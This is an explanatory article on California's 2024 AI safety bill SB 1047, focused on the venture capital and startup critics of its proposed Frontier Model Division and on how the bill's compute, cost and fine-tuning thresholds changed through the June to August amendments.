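# Venture capital and startup critics of the AI regulators proposed in California's SB 1047

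## February to June 2024: the bill and the regulator it proposed

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required the companies that trained them to guard against catastrophic harm, and the versions before August would also have created a state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them. Some of the bill's loudest opponents were investors in young AI companies and the founders they backed. They objected to both the duties and the regulator, which they expected to extend its reach from a few very large models to smaller developers and open-source models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify). The Legislature passed the bill in late August, without the Division, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

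Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and introduced it on 7 February. It had three sponsors, the term in California's legislature for outside groups that help draft a bill and lobby for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which worried about catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group; and Economic Security California Action, which based much of its case for the bill on the dominance of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing.

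Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm whose holdings in 2024 included Mistral, a French developer of open-source models. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, gives very young companies money and advice in exchange for equity, and by 2024 a large share of the companies it accepted were building on AI. Most of these companies used or modified other firms' models, so it mattered to them whether the law would cover those who used or modified a model as well as its original developer.

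### What developers would have had to do

The details of developers' duties changed from draft to draft, but the main requirements stayed the same. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build the means to shut down the copies under the developer's control, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run. Before release, the developer had to put safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained. That term meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes on its own, or other harm of similar gravity. The developer also had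 to certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Other parts of the bill protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### Which models counted

SB 1047 applied to "covered models," which it defined mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. To be covered, a model had to exceed a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Wiener took the number from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. By estimates at the time, the largest models of early 2024 had used about a tenth of that, so no model on the market yet exceeded the threshold.

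The bill's early text had a second test for which models it covered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quoted a clause that also covered any model whose training made it likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". The clause could therefore reach a model trained with less computation. It was meant to account for better training methods, which let developers get the same performance from fewer operations each year. But because the comparison was fixed at 2024, the clause would still have covered a model in 2028 that matched the 2024 frontier, even if such models had become cheap and ordinary by then.

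The committee was concerned instead that it was unclear who would choose the benchmarks. The bill partly addressed this by directing the Division to issue guidance on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for deciding which models were covered. This gave the regulator some say over the law's scope from early on, though only in an advisory role.

That clause was still in the bill when the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2024). Amendments on 5 June removed it and added the cost threshold. From then on, a newly trained model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. The dollar figure would rise with inflation from 2026. The newsletter Transformer reported Wiener's explanation under the headline *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to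 cover startups'* (2024).

Some of the bill's supporters thought Wiener had conceded too much. In *SB 1047 is weakened* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the price of computation keeps falling, so $100 million buys more of it every year. A developer could soon train a model past 10^26 FLOP for less than that, and the bill would not apply. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP already cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. If Clark was right, the cost threshold would soon determine which new models were covered, and the law's reach over them would shrink relative to the technology without any amendment, whereas the investors feared it would grow.

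The bill had a separate rule for when a fine-tuned model stopped being the original developer's responsibility. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on new data, and companies that cannot afford to train a large model from scratch often fine-tune someone else's. The 5 June text set the threshold at 25 percent of the computation used to train the original. The 18 June amendments replaced that share with a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computation became the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. If the fine-tuning used less, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had to take reasonable precautions against it causing critical harm. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also covered model derivatives.

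The $100 million condition did not apply to fine-tunes. At Clark's prices, 3×10^25 FLOP would have cost between $21 million and $33 million, still far more than most young startups could spend on one training run.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which proposed the fixed threshold, had doubts about whether it was set at a sensible level. Its analysis compared two figures for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Leaked specifications suggested that it was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI's documentation suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training, whereas the threshold was nearly a third of the computation that made a model covered. A developer would therefore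 have had to answer for copies that strangers had altered very heavily, and the committee was not sure that any developer could do so.

A lower fine-tuning threshold would have relieved original developers of responsibility for more modified versions of their models. This would have helped publishers of open-source models most, because they cannot monitor what happens to the copies. It would also have made more of the companies that fine-tuned models into regulated developers. Venture investors had funded both original developers and companies that did fine-tuning.

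### What the Division would have done

In the text of 5 June the Division was a new office inside California's Department of Technology. Its main duties were to:

- review developers' yearly certifications and publish a summary of what it found;
- advise the Attorney General on possible violations;
- issue guidance, standards and best practices, including more specific requirements under the duties in the bill;
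- set up a scheme for accrediting outside auditors, whom developers could use if they wished;
- charge fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of its own work.

The proposed regulator would also have published anonymized safety incident reports and appointed a committee on open-source AI. It would have drafted model jury instructions for cases under the law, and the state's Judicial Council could have chosen whether to adopt them.

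The Attorney General, California's elected chief law officer, would have brought cases under the bill, and judges would have decided them. The Division could not have taken anyone to court, and the bill created no licence for it to grant or refuse. A developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For the least expensive models the bill covered, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court could have ordered a developer to delete a model only after actual harm or if there was an imminent threat to public safety.

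The Division would have had no power to issue regulations, the binding rules that an agency makes under a statute, but it could have added to developers' duties by publishing guidance. Guidance is advice that does not bind by itself, but a statute can require people to follow it. The bill's June text would have required developers of covered models to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency), as well as industry best practices. A developer's safety protocol would also have had to meet any further criteria in the Division's guidance.

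Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers could not tell what would count as an industry best practice. Wiener had left the definition open on purpose, because the field was changing too fast for a fixed list. The Senate Judiciary Committee sympathised with that aim but called the language "arguably overly vague". It suggested that the bill needed more clarity and more oversight, perhaps through mandatory audits.

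### The amendments of 18 June

The Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of this and approved the amended bill on 18 June by 8 votes to 0, with three members not voting.

| | Text of 5 June | After the June amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The Division's guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP; the Division only advises on which models the law covers | 10^26 FLOP at first; from 2027 the Division resets it by yearly regulation |
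| Fine-tuning threshold | 25 percent of the computation used for the original model | 3×10^25 FLOP at first; from 2027 the Division resets it by yearly regulation |
| Outside audits | Optional | Mandatory from 2028, by auditors whom the Division accredits |
| Exemption for models without hazardous capabilities | Available if the developer certifies the model | None |
| The Division's place | Department of Technology | Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board |

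The first row shows a real concession to developers, because the Division could no longer create duties by publishing a document. Developers would still have had to weigh the Division's advice, and one that ignored it might have had to justify that decision in court.

The Division gained power over the law's scope. The privacy committee gave reasons for letting the compute threshold move up or down. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP dangerous, and the European Union's AI Act already used that lower number. Models trained with 10^26 FLOP might instead prove harmless, and testing them all would then waste time once models a thousand times larger existed. If the Division adopted no regulation by 1 January 2027, the original numbers would stay in force until it did. The committee also wrote limits on this discretion into the bill and reserved changes to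 the $100 million figure for the Legislature.

The removal of the exemption drew less notice than it deserved. Under the earlier text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a covered model had no hazardous capabilities, for instance because it was no more capable than a model already known to be harmless. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had called this a catch-22, since a developer had to judge the model before training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered that developers didn't need the exemption to begin training. The privacy committee removed it anyway, because it found the exemption confusing and saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a law that assumed larger models were riskier. Mowshowitz had valued the exemption as the bill's protection against regulating harmless models by mistake. Without it, any developer brought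 under the law by a new threshold would have had to meet all of its duties.

The committee created the Board of Frontier Models to supervise a stronger regulator. The Governor would appoint three of its five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would choose one each. The Division moved from the Department of Technology to the department's parent agency, the Government Operations Agency.

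The committee's analysis said a supervisor was needed because the changes let the Division "determine which entities are subject to the provisions of this bill", and also how strictly to enforce compliance. The quoted phrase is a fair description of the Division's power over thresholds, within the limits the committee had set. The claim about enforcement is less exact, because enforcement stayed with the Attorney General. It makes sense only if it refers to the Division's influence over audits. From 2028 no developer could release a covered model without a certificate from an auditor whom the Division had accredited, so a strict accreditation standard would have made the law strict.

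This second power lasted about two weeks. The California Legislature's text of 3 July kept the yearly audits but dropped accreditation, leaving the Division to publish guidance on how to conduct an audit. The Division kept its authority over the two thresholds until August, when legislators removed the Division from the bill and the Government Operations Agency took over updating them (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*).

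## June and July 2024: what the investors and founders claimed, and the author's reply

Investors made most of their public case against SB 1047 in June 2024, after the Senate had passed the bill and while the Assembly was rewriting it. On 6 June, a16z began with a podcast episode introducing the bill, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024). On 19 June, the firm published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an edited interview with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners. Midha said the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors, and argued for "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that the state should pursue people who misuse models and not the developers.

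Y Combinator followed on 21 June with a letter to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) first reported the letter and counted "more than 140 AI startup founders" as signatories. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) later gave the figure as more than 130 founders, and ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* as more than 140 companies. Politico's figure is probably the safest, since Y Combinator itself described the letter as the work of its founders. The signatories wrote that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". ITPro's summary lists four concerns, none of them about the Division: liability for other people's misuse, a compute threshold that would soon look arbitrary, companies leaving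 the state, and a "kill switch" for models.

a16z also published an open letter, about a week before Wiener replied. In it, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, the firm predicted that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and chill investment and small business.

Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He took their claims one at a time and called several of them false. He also complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023.

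Another a16z partner, Martin Casado, became one of the bill's most prominent opponents and explained his objections at length in August to a colleague, Sriram Krishnan, in the podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. Casado attacked the threshold, the liability and the likely effect on open-source models. He said only that developers would report to a state agency, and that the agency's place in government kept changing, when he discussed the regulator. In December, as Brice (2024) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, he called SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills before American lawmakers because it made developers liable. He added that venture capitalists have an obvious bias and should not lead such debates, but that in this one "I was actually driving the conversation".

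### A fixed number and a falling price

Midha mainly objected that the compute threshold was fixed while the technology improved. He argued that better algorithms and cheaper chips would soon let developers match a 10^26 FLOP model with far fewer operations, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". The premise was reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the bill didn't cover new models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they were. His argument did apply to the benchmark clause in the text that the Senate passed in May, but legislators had deleted that clause two weeks before the interview appeared.

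Cheaper computing can take a model outside the law's scope. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 1.44×10^18 operations in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A model just over that size exceeds both thresholds. If the rent falls to $1.40, the same run costs about $97 million, and the law no longer applies to the model. The table shows the effect of three rental prices on that model and on two developers with fixed budgets for a single training run.

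| | $2.00 per chip-hour | $1.40 per chip-hour | $0.70 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model just over 10^26 FLOP | $139 million: covered | $97 million: not covered | $49 million: not covered |
| A developer spending $90 million | 6.5×10^25 FLOP: not covered | 9.3×10^25 FLOP: not covered | 1.9×10^26 FLOP: not covered |
| A developer spending $120 million | 8.6×10^25 FLOP: not covered | 1.2×10^26 FLOP: covered | 2.5×10^26 FLOP: covered |

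As computing gets cheaper, the law covers fewer models of a given size, as Mowshowitz had warned. Cheaper computing can bring a developer who keeps spending $120 million under the law, but never one who spends less than $100 million on a new model. Other opponents of the bill objected to the narrowing instead. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) called it "nonsensical" that one company might be regulated for a model that a competitor could train more cheaply six months later without any regulation.

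The investors had a better case that rising budgets could have widened the law's reach. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed" $100 million. He also cited an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, spending would double every year even if the price of computation halved annually. Casado said that he worked with several private companies that would soon do $100 million training runs. His example was a startup that had raised $130 million and spent 80 percent of it, or $104 million, on chips over five years.

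Wiener argued that anyone who could spend $100 million on one model was a large lab, not a startup. Much of the quarrel was therefore about what "startup" meant. The investors meant a young company backed by venture capital, whatever its budget, while most people who heard that the bill would hurt startups probably imagined something much smaller. Ramaswamy's evidence was also weaker than his claim. He showed that several young companies had raised more than $100 million, but not that they had spent that much on computation for a single model.

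One recurring historical comparison was mistaken. Midha's interviewer said that a 1990s Macintosh would have counted as a national security threat under "this bill's parameters", and Ramaswamy brought up the export controls of the 1990s, which would have applied to today's smartphones. Those controls limited how fast a computer could run, whereas SB 1047's threshold was based on the total operations used to train a model. At Ramaswamy's figure of 15.8 trillion operations per second, an iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

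Casado objected to the threshold for a different reason, arguing that the amount of computation used to train a model does not indicate how dangerous it is. He said someone could spend $1 million training a small model on classified information and produce a weapon, while a $100 million model might be harmless. Y Combinator's founders had made a milder version of this argument, and Wiener conceded part of it. He defended the 10^26 FLOP threshold as a way to exclude models that tests had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. He also pointed out that recent amendments let the Division change the threshold starting in 2027, with advice from researchers, industry and open-source developers.

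Wiener offered the regulator's new power to move the threshold as the remedy for a fixed one, but some critics disliked that power more than a fixed threshold. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of a small AI company, told Goldman in July that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim", and that the officials could move the threshold "up or down". In August, a16z objected to how much discretion this gave the Division.

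In the podcast with Casado, Krishnan argued that regulation tends to spread. For example, he said, a year or two after developers submitted their safety plans, someone could compare the plans and declare open-source models unsafe because their developers had written less detailed ones. Wiener was less committed to the Division than his letter suggests. He later told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he was "not wedded" to it.

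### What counts as the cost of training

Midha thought the $100 million condition was no better than the compute threshold, because nobody had defined training costs. He asked whether they included data purchases, researchers' pay, earlier training runs, human feedback on the model's answers, and a base model that someone else had trained.

The bill settled most of these questions by counting only the cost of computation, at cloud prices. It excluded salaries, data purchases and the wages of people who rated a model's answers. A company that fine-tuned another firm's model didn't have to add the original cost either, because fine-tuning had a separate threshold measured in computation.

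Casado asked whether the $100 million meant a single training run or several, and what would happen to a model that a company had worked on for five years. The bill does not clearly settle whether computation spent on abandoned attempts counts toward the final model, so a developer could have reached different totals in good faith. Two developers could also have picked different cloud prices, and in the worked example, the difference between $1.40 and $2 an hour decides whether the law applies. But only companies already spending close to $100 million on computation would have faced that problem. Midha's prediction of a "massive burden" on small teams and academics is hard to accept, since they could easily have seen that they were far below $100 million.

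The coalition letter's signatories also worried that the Division would look through companies' finances to check that they weren't secretly training covered models. The bill had developers make the first assessment, and its list of the Division's duties did not include inspecting accounts. The Attorney General might still have asked for the records in a serious dispute over a model near the threshold for coverage.

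### Whether courts could stretch the law to ordinary software

Y Combinator's founders wrote that "courts could easily interpret SB 1047 to apply to even pedestrian software". They gave Google's search algorithm and social media recommendation systems as examples of what a court might call a frontier model.

Wiener replied that the bill did not use "frontier model" as a legal category. The phrase did appear in the bill's title and the regulator's name, which may explain the confusion. The bill defined "artificial intelligence model" very broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Wiener said the definition resembled the one in President Biden's executive order, and that legislators had consulted European Union officials to keep it consistent with the AI Act.

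a16z wasn't satisfied with this. Ramaswamy pointed out in August that the bill left "outputs", "influence" and "environments" undefined, and warned that it might sweep in ordinary tools.

He was right that the definition was broad. A recommendation system probably fits it, and a spam filter might too. But the developer of a new model had no duties under the bill unless the model also took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train, and no court could have ignored those thresholds. A search engine could have become a covered model only if its owner trained it with more computation than any public model had yet used, and few people would call such a system pedestrian software.

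### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator's founders concluded from the yearly certification under penalty of perjury that "developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In the letter, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, they also claimed that no other product faces this standard of liability.

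Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Wiener called the founders' claim "a scare tactic" and compared the certification to a tax return or a driving licence application, where lying is a crime but an honest mistake is not. He wrote that neither a wrong prediction about how a model would behave nor any harm the model later caused was perjury. On the day of the founders' letter, he had told Politico that the bill was not "going to send anyone to prison". Strictly speaking, that was too strong, because a developer who lied to the Division could have gone to prison, an exception Wiener stated in his letter of 1 July.

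a16z came back to the subject on 2 August with a more careful argument. Ramaswamy accepted that perjury is "generally" a matter of purposeful conduct, but said that the test in California is "willfulness", which requires a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the facts. The difficulty, in his view, lay in what officers would have to swear to. They would have to describe the nature and size of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and the risk that their own safety protocol would fail to prevent them. These are judgments about things that have not happened. An officer who considered some remote disaster and left it out might later have to explain the omission to a prosecutor. Lawyers would therefore advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less useful to the Division, and startups would have to pay outside counsel to write them.

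This abandons most of what the founders had claimed. A developer who never thought of a particular misuse would not have lied about it. To convict an officer, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew a statement was false, which is very hard when the statement is an estimate. Still, the word "perjury" could plausibly have frightened honest people into defensive paperwork. Wiener's comparison with a tax return doesn't fully answer that concern, because most entries on a tax return are facts the taxpayer can look up.

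In June, BSA, a trade association for software companies, also pointed out that some of the duties developers would certify depended on guidance the new Division had yet to issue. That month's amendments eased the problem, since developers would have had only to consider the guidance.

Midha overstated the bill's civil liability provisions when he said that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed harms. As the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Ramaswamy later made a narrower and fairer complaint, that the bill explained what reasonable assurance did not mean but never defined it.

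Wiener stressed that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. He said SB 1047 added a suit that only the Attorney General could bring, and only if the developer had skipped its safety work "and if a catastrophe then occurs". That last condition made the bill sound milder than it was, because the June text let a court fine a developer for a violation even if no catastrophe had occurred.

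Both firms also predicted that developers would leave California. Wiener answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the law would apply to any developer doing business in the state. Ramaswamy replied that the bill contained no such rule, and that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. In his letter, Wiener does not cite a clause that extends the law to developers outside California.

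### The shutdown rule and open-source models

Y Combinator's founders feared that the shutdown requirement "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Once a company publishes a model's parameters, people run copies on their own machines, and the company cannot shut them down. If the requirement had applied to those copies, nobody could have lawfully published a covered model.

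Wiener said he had never intended this. The shutdown requirement applied only to models within the developer's control, and the June amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. He also pointed out that the Division would have to consult open-source developers when making regulations.

Ramaswamy disputed Wiener's reading, writing that the amended definition of a full shutdown limited the duty to covered model derivatives the developer controlled, but set no such limit for covered models themselves. The drafting was uneven, but the bill counted unmodified copies as covered model derivatives, so the limit applied to a copy that a stranger had downloaded. Only the developer's own original fell outside the limit, and the developer could shut that down. On the most natural reading Wiener was right, although one more phrase in the definition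 would have settled the question.

Ramaswamy also argued that attackers might exploit a shutdown mechanism, much as they exploit a deliberate weakness in encryption. He added that developers would have to build the mechanism into every model, because they needed it before training began, when they could not yet know whether a model would be covered. This second objection is weak, because a company plans and pays for a run of 10^26 operations well in advance and knows roughly how large it will be. He had a stronger point when he warned that startups relying on another company's covered model could suddenly lose access to it if a court ordered a shutdown.

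Liability was a bigger threat to open-source releases than the shutdown rule. A developer that published a covered model would still have been responsible for its derivatives, including most of the copies fine-tuned by strangers. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes Wiener facing a sceptical audience on this subject at Y Combinator's headquarters. Critics there worried that companies such as Meta would stop publishing their largest models, on which many startups relied.

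Casado believed that Meta would stop publishing its models because its training runs already cost more than $100 million and the extent of its liability was unclear. He cited Meta's recent decision to withhold a model from the European Union over its regulations. To be covered by SB 1047, a model also had to exceed 10^26 FLOP, which by Wiener's account no public model had done. Meta could therefore have kept publishing its existing models, but the next generation was at risk. Losing access to those models could have hurt startups even if they never trained a covered model or filed anything with the Division. Wiener's assurance that the bill did not apply to startups did not address that risk.

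## August 2024: could the regulator have reached smaller developers?

In his letter of 2 August, Ramaswamy made the investors' most specific objection to the Division itself, which was about its power to reset the two compute thresholds starting in 2027. He wrote that the bill placed "no requirements or guardrails" on this power and did not guarantee that the Division would restrain itself. He expected more and more startups to come under its authority.

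He was wrong that there were no requirements. Under the text of 3 July, which he was discussing, each update had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to target the models that posed "the greatest risk" of critical harm. The Division also had to consider how much computation had gone into models already identified as likely to cause such harm, any similar thresholds in federal law, and input from academics, industry, government and open-source developers. California's general rules for agencies would also have required it to publish any proposed regulation, take public comments, and submit the result to the state's Office of Administrative Law.

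Legislators often leave such numbers to an agency. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common arrangement in which a statute sets the basic definition and an agency adds technical detail and keeps the definition up to date. The bill left the Division only two numbers to fill in, though Ramaswamy wrote that it could also "otherwise amend" the definition.

The Assembly's privacy committee, by contrast, understated the Division's discretion when it called it "considerably constrained". An agency can take a factor into account and still choose almost any number, and the bill set no minimum or maximum for either compute threshold. "Greatest risk" is also hard to determine when nobody has yet seen a model cause a critical harm. A developer could have challenged a regulation in court, but judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions. For small companies,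 the more reliable protection was in the parts of the bill that the Division could not change, and those parts treated new models and fine-tuned models very differently.

### New models

Only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold for new models, so the Division's power over the compute threshold was much weaker than it looked.

At the $2 per chip-hour of the earlier example, $100 million buys about 7.2×10^25 FLOP. If the Division had cut the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the law would also have covered new models trained with between 7.2×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of between $100 million and $139 million. At $1.40 per chip-hour, the cut would have added no models, because any training run costing more than $100 million would already have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* makes the general point that the compute condition could exempt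 a model that met the cost condition but could not bring in one that didn't. As computing became cheaper, lowering the threshold would therefore have brought in fewer new models. The large sums that startups had raised, which Ramaswamy cited, don't change this, because the cost condition applied to the computing cost of a single model.

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), judged that the requirements were "less likely to impact AI startups, at least in the near term". The qualification was sensible, since a later Legislature could have lowered the cost threshold. The privacy committee had said this might be necessary if the price of training a 10^26 FLOP model fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harm. But the Division could not have lowered the threshold itself, because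 that would have required the Legislature to pass another bill.

### Fine-tuned models

The critics had a much better case on fine-tuned models. The Division could also reset the fine-tuning threshold, and the July text set no minimum cost for a model to count as one.

Fine-tuning a covered model with 10^24 FLOP of computation costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A startup that did this would have used a thirtieth of the computation needed to count as a developer under the initial threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP. Its model would have been a covered model derivative, and the startup would have had no duties. But if the Division had reset the threshold to 5×10^23 FLOP in 2027, the startup would have become the developer of a new covered model. It would have needed its own safety protocol, a way to shut the model down, a yearly certification and, from 2028, a yearly audit.

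The startup also could not have been sure how large a fine it faced. The maximum for a first violation, 10 percent of the cost of computation, would have been about $140,000 if only the startup's own computation counted, but more than $10 million if the original training counted too.

The privacy committee had already given a reason to lower the threshold by noting that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, one pass through that many tokens takes about 5×10^17 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. That much computing costs less than a dollar. A threshold at that level would have made almost everyone who fine-tuned a covered model a regulated developer. No sensible regulator would have chosen it, and it would have been hard to reconcile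 with the instruction to target the greatest risks. But the initial threshold corresponded to about $42 million of computing at the same price, and the bill set no lower limit for the Division between that and a dollar.

A startup could have stayed outside the law by fine-tuning a model too small to be covered, and in August 2024 every public model was still that small. The risk was to companies that would want to build on the next generation of models.

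Wiener did not acknowledge this gap when he replied on 11 August to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California who had criticised the bill. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he wrote that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies" and covered only models costing over $100 million to train and derivatives that someone had "overhauled at significant expense". That was a fair account of the initial thresholds. From 2027, though, the Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold enough to cover derivatives made without significant expense.

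### Two mistakes in a16z's letter

Ramaswamy had noticed that the bill applied to fine-tuned models whatever they cost. He then weakened a good argument by misreading two definitions.

He counted three existing models that exceeded 3×10^25 FLOP: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest Llama 3.1 and, probably, GPT-4. There had been none 16 months earlier, and he predicted that the number of models under the law would at least triple within the year. But he used the threshold for fine-tuning. The threshold for newly trained models, like his three examples, was 10^26 FLOP, so the correct count was zero. It probably wouldn't have stayed at zero for long, because at the growth rate he cited, 4.1-fold a year, developers would go from 3×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about ten months.

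He also wrote that, in practice, the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way," because the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum and included copies changed without fine-tuning. He described that definition correctly, but the safety duties fell only on developers, and the bill's definition of a developer did have a minimum. A startup that connected a covered model to its own software would have made a derivative without becoming a developer.

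### Guidance and the open-source committee

A regulator can also gain influence without bringing anyone new under the law. Ramaswamy argued that courts and other regulators often treat official guidelines, even non-binding ones, as a sign of what counts as reasonable conduct. The two California cases he cited only modestly support this. By his own summary, one court said it could review non-binding guidelines, and the other called an agency's opinion letters useful.

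The bill's July text supports him better than the cases do, since it required developers to consider the Division's guidance. The Division was also to draft jury instructions on how to judge whether a developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of similar developers. If the Judicial Council had adopted these instructions, the Division's idea of good practice could have carried real weight at trial.

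Still, that would mostly have affected companies with covered models, because the bill gave smaller developers no safety duties for the guidance to clarify. Someone suing a smaller developer for ordinary negligence might have cited the guidance anyway, but the developer could have answered that the Division had written it for much larger models.

Ramaswamy's reading of the open-source advisory committee is harder to defend. He thought the bill envisaged separate rules for open-source models, and that the committee's guidelines could only add to developers' burdens because the bill already set minimum duties for every covered model. But the committee had no power to make rules. Its guidelines were to help developers evaluate open-source models that "lack the ability to cause or enable critical harms". It would also advise the Legislature on incentives, such as tax credits, for open-source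 models the bill did not cover, and advise the Division on future policy.

He feared that the Attorney General might sue an open-source developer whose certification departed from the guidelines. The guidelines would have applied only to a model that was large enough for the law to cover but unable to cause a critical harm, and a lawsuit over such a model would have been weak. He was right that any tax credits would have needed separate legislation. Anyone worried about mission creep might also reasonably have asked why a regulator of the largest models needed a committee to write evaluation guidelines for models that could not cause such harm.

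### Whether the Division would have looked for more to regulate

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, and the economist Tyler Cowen warned that regulators look for things to regulate. The Division would have focused on frontier models, with perhaps a handful of companies to oversee in its first years. Even officials without selfish motives could have wanted to oversee more, because the public would have blamed them if a model outside the law had contributed to a disaster, while few people would have noticed if founders had decided not to start a company.

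The concern in the coalition letter that the Division would investigate companies' finances is a version of the same argument, since a regulator that doesn't know who has crossed a threshold has a reason to check everyone near it. Even without the power to inspect accounts, the Division could have learned something from the customer checks the bill required of cloud companies. For each customer covered by these checks, the companies had to record the business purpose and means of payment, keep appropriate records for seven years and hand them over on request. Because fine-tuning could create a covered model, a lower fine-tuning threshold might have extended these checks to many more customers.

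The Division had less to gain financially. The bill capped its fees at its reasonable costs, and only fees, not fines, would have gone into its fund. Regulating more companies would have meant more work and therefore higher permitted fees, so the Division could still have grown, but it could have spent the fees only if the Legislature appropriated the money.

The regulator's workload might have discouraged it from covering smaller developers. One reason the privacy committee gave for letting the compute threshold rise was to avoid "overwhelming the Frontier Model Division" with harmless models.

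The incentive argument is therefore most persuasive where the bill left the Division discretion. The cost threshold would have kept even an ambitious regulator from reaching smaller developers of new models, but the treatment of fine-tuned models depended heavily on the judgment of people the Governor and the Legislature had yet to appoint.

### The amendments of 15 August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–3 on 15 August, subject to amendments that removed the Division. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change responded to people worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Anthropic had asked Wiener to drop the Division in a July letter.

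The final text gave the Division's three main powers to the Government Operations Agency: resetting the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. The table compares the July text with the final text.

| | Text of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who resets the compute and fine-tuning thresholds | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members, who supervise the Division | Nine members, who must approve all regulations and guidance |
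| Models that the thresholds should target | Those posing the "greatest risk" | Those posing "significant risk" |
| Minimum cost of a covered fine-tune | None | $10 million |
| Standards for audits | Guidance | Binding regulations |
| First yearly audits | 2028 | 2026 |
| Regulator's power to charge fees | Yes, up to its reasonable costs | None |

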